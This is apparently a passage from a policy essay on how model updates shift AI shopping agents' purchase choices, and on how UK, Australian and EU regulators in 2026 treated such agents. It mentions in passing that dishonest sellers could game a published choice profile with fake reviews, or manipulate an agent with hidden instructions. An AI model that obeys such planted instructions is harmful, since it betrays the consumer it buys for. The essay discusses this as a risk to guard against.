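Platforms have their own reasons to retest after an update. If a shop charges sellers for the top row, the value of that placement depends on the model and can change with a release, as it did with the Gemini update. Badges can also amplify a change in agents' choices. Suppose a shop gives its "Overall Pick" badge to whichever toilet paper sells best. After the Gemini update, the badge could pass from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and since that badge makes Gemini 2.5 Flash much more likely to choose a product, Angel Soft's lead would grow.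 A shop could prevent this by excluding agents' purchases, if it can identify them, from the sales figures it uses to award badges. For scarce goods, it could also show remaining capacity, which reduced crowding in the freight simulation.

The single-screen test costs hundreds or thousands of dollars per release, so cost is a weak objection to developers producing choice profiles. It is a stronger objection to making every company that builds an agent test its complete product, because that involves long browsing sessions, which cost far more.

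A more serious concern is that dishonest sellers could use a published profile to game the model's choices. If the profile showed how much an extra 0.1 stars raises a product's chance of being chosen, they could estimate how much a few fake reviews would help. But anyone who can pay to use the model can already measure this with the ACES code, so secrecy mainly disadvantages sellers who can't afford to. A reasonable compromise is to publish the effects of broad features, such as price and position, but not which phrases work best, and to keep the fresh assortments private until after the test.

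The third objection is that a bare model may behave differently from the product people use, which adds its own instructions, memory and search tools. An update could therefore shift the bare model's choices but barely change the product's, or the reverse could happen if the company rewrote the product's instructions on the same day.

Tests on bare models still give early warning, but the shifts they measure aren't sales forecasts. The company that runs the agent is best placed to test how the full product's choices change. Before switching models, it could run the same panel through that product, using one test account with no history and several with fixed purchase histories. Outsiders could check a small sample through ordinary accounts.

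### What regulators said in 2026

In 2026, regulators treated updates mainly as a consumer protection issue. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that a business is responsible for its agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A shop whose agent began to mislead customers after an update therefore could not simply blame the model's developer.

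The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and three other UK regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November 2026 that they expect firms offering personal AI agents to assess later product changes against the law, as well as the product they first launch, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). The CMA also said it would keep reviewing how Muse, Meta's personal agent, works in practice. Malcolm (2026), writing for the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out a similar continuing duty in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. ChannelNews' *ACCC Warns Shoppers Over AI-Powered Purchases During Black Friday Sales* reports that Australia's competition regulator encouraged businesses to test their AI systems regularly.

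None of these statements, as published or summarised, includes a test for shifts in what agents buy. Legal 500 advises businesses that add another company's agent to their service to specify in the contract which changes require notice, testing or approval. Its examples are access to new data, a connection to a new service and the removal of a confirmation step. None of these would apply if a new model only led the agent to choose a different lamp. A retailer could cover this case by adding to the list any shift in the agent's choices that exceeds an agreed threshold on an agreed panel.

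*Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that some respondents to the UK regulators' work on AI and consumers called for traceable logs of agents' actions. If the logs recorded which model snapshot an agent used, an investigator could check whether a fall in a product's sales coincided with an update.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, with rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, describes a duty to disclose any payment or conflict of interest behind a proposed purchase and to get the consumer's confirmation. The analysis mentions no duty to announce model updates, but two other provisions could matter after an update. Courts and authorities could order a company to disclose evidence of how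 an online practice works, which might include test results. A trader held liable for an unfair practice could also seek compensation from a business partner that contributed to it, and the proposal links this right to third-party software. It is unclear whether the ban on manipulative design would cover sellers who manipulate an agent, for instance with hidden instructions, because it does not mention them. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

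The ICO observed that a relatively small number of foundation models power many AI tools, and it obtained data protection changes or commitments from ten of the largest developers. The same approach could work for update notices, because an agreement with a few developers would cover agents from many companies.

The CMA's competition concern about shared models is that the few companies controlling foundation models might favour their own agents or shut out rival ones, according to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*. An update that moves sales from Cottonelle to Angel Soft doesn't raise this concern, because the model's developer sells neither brand.
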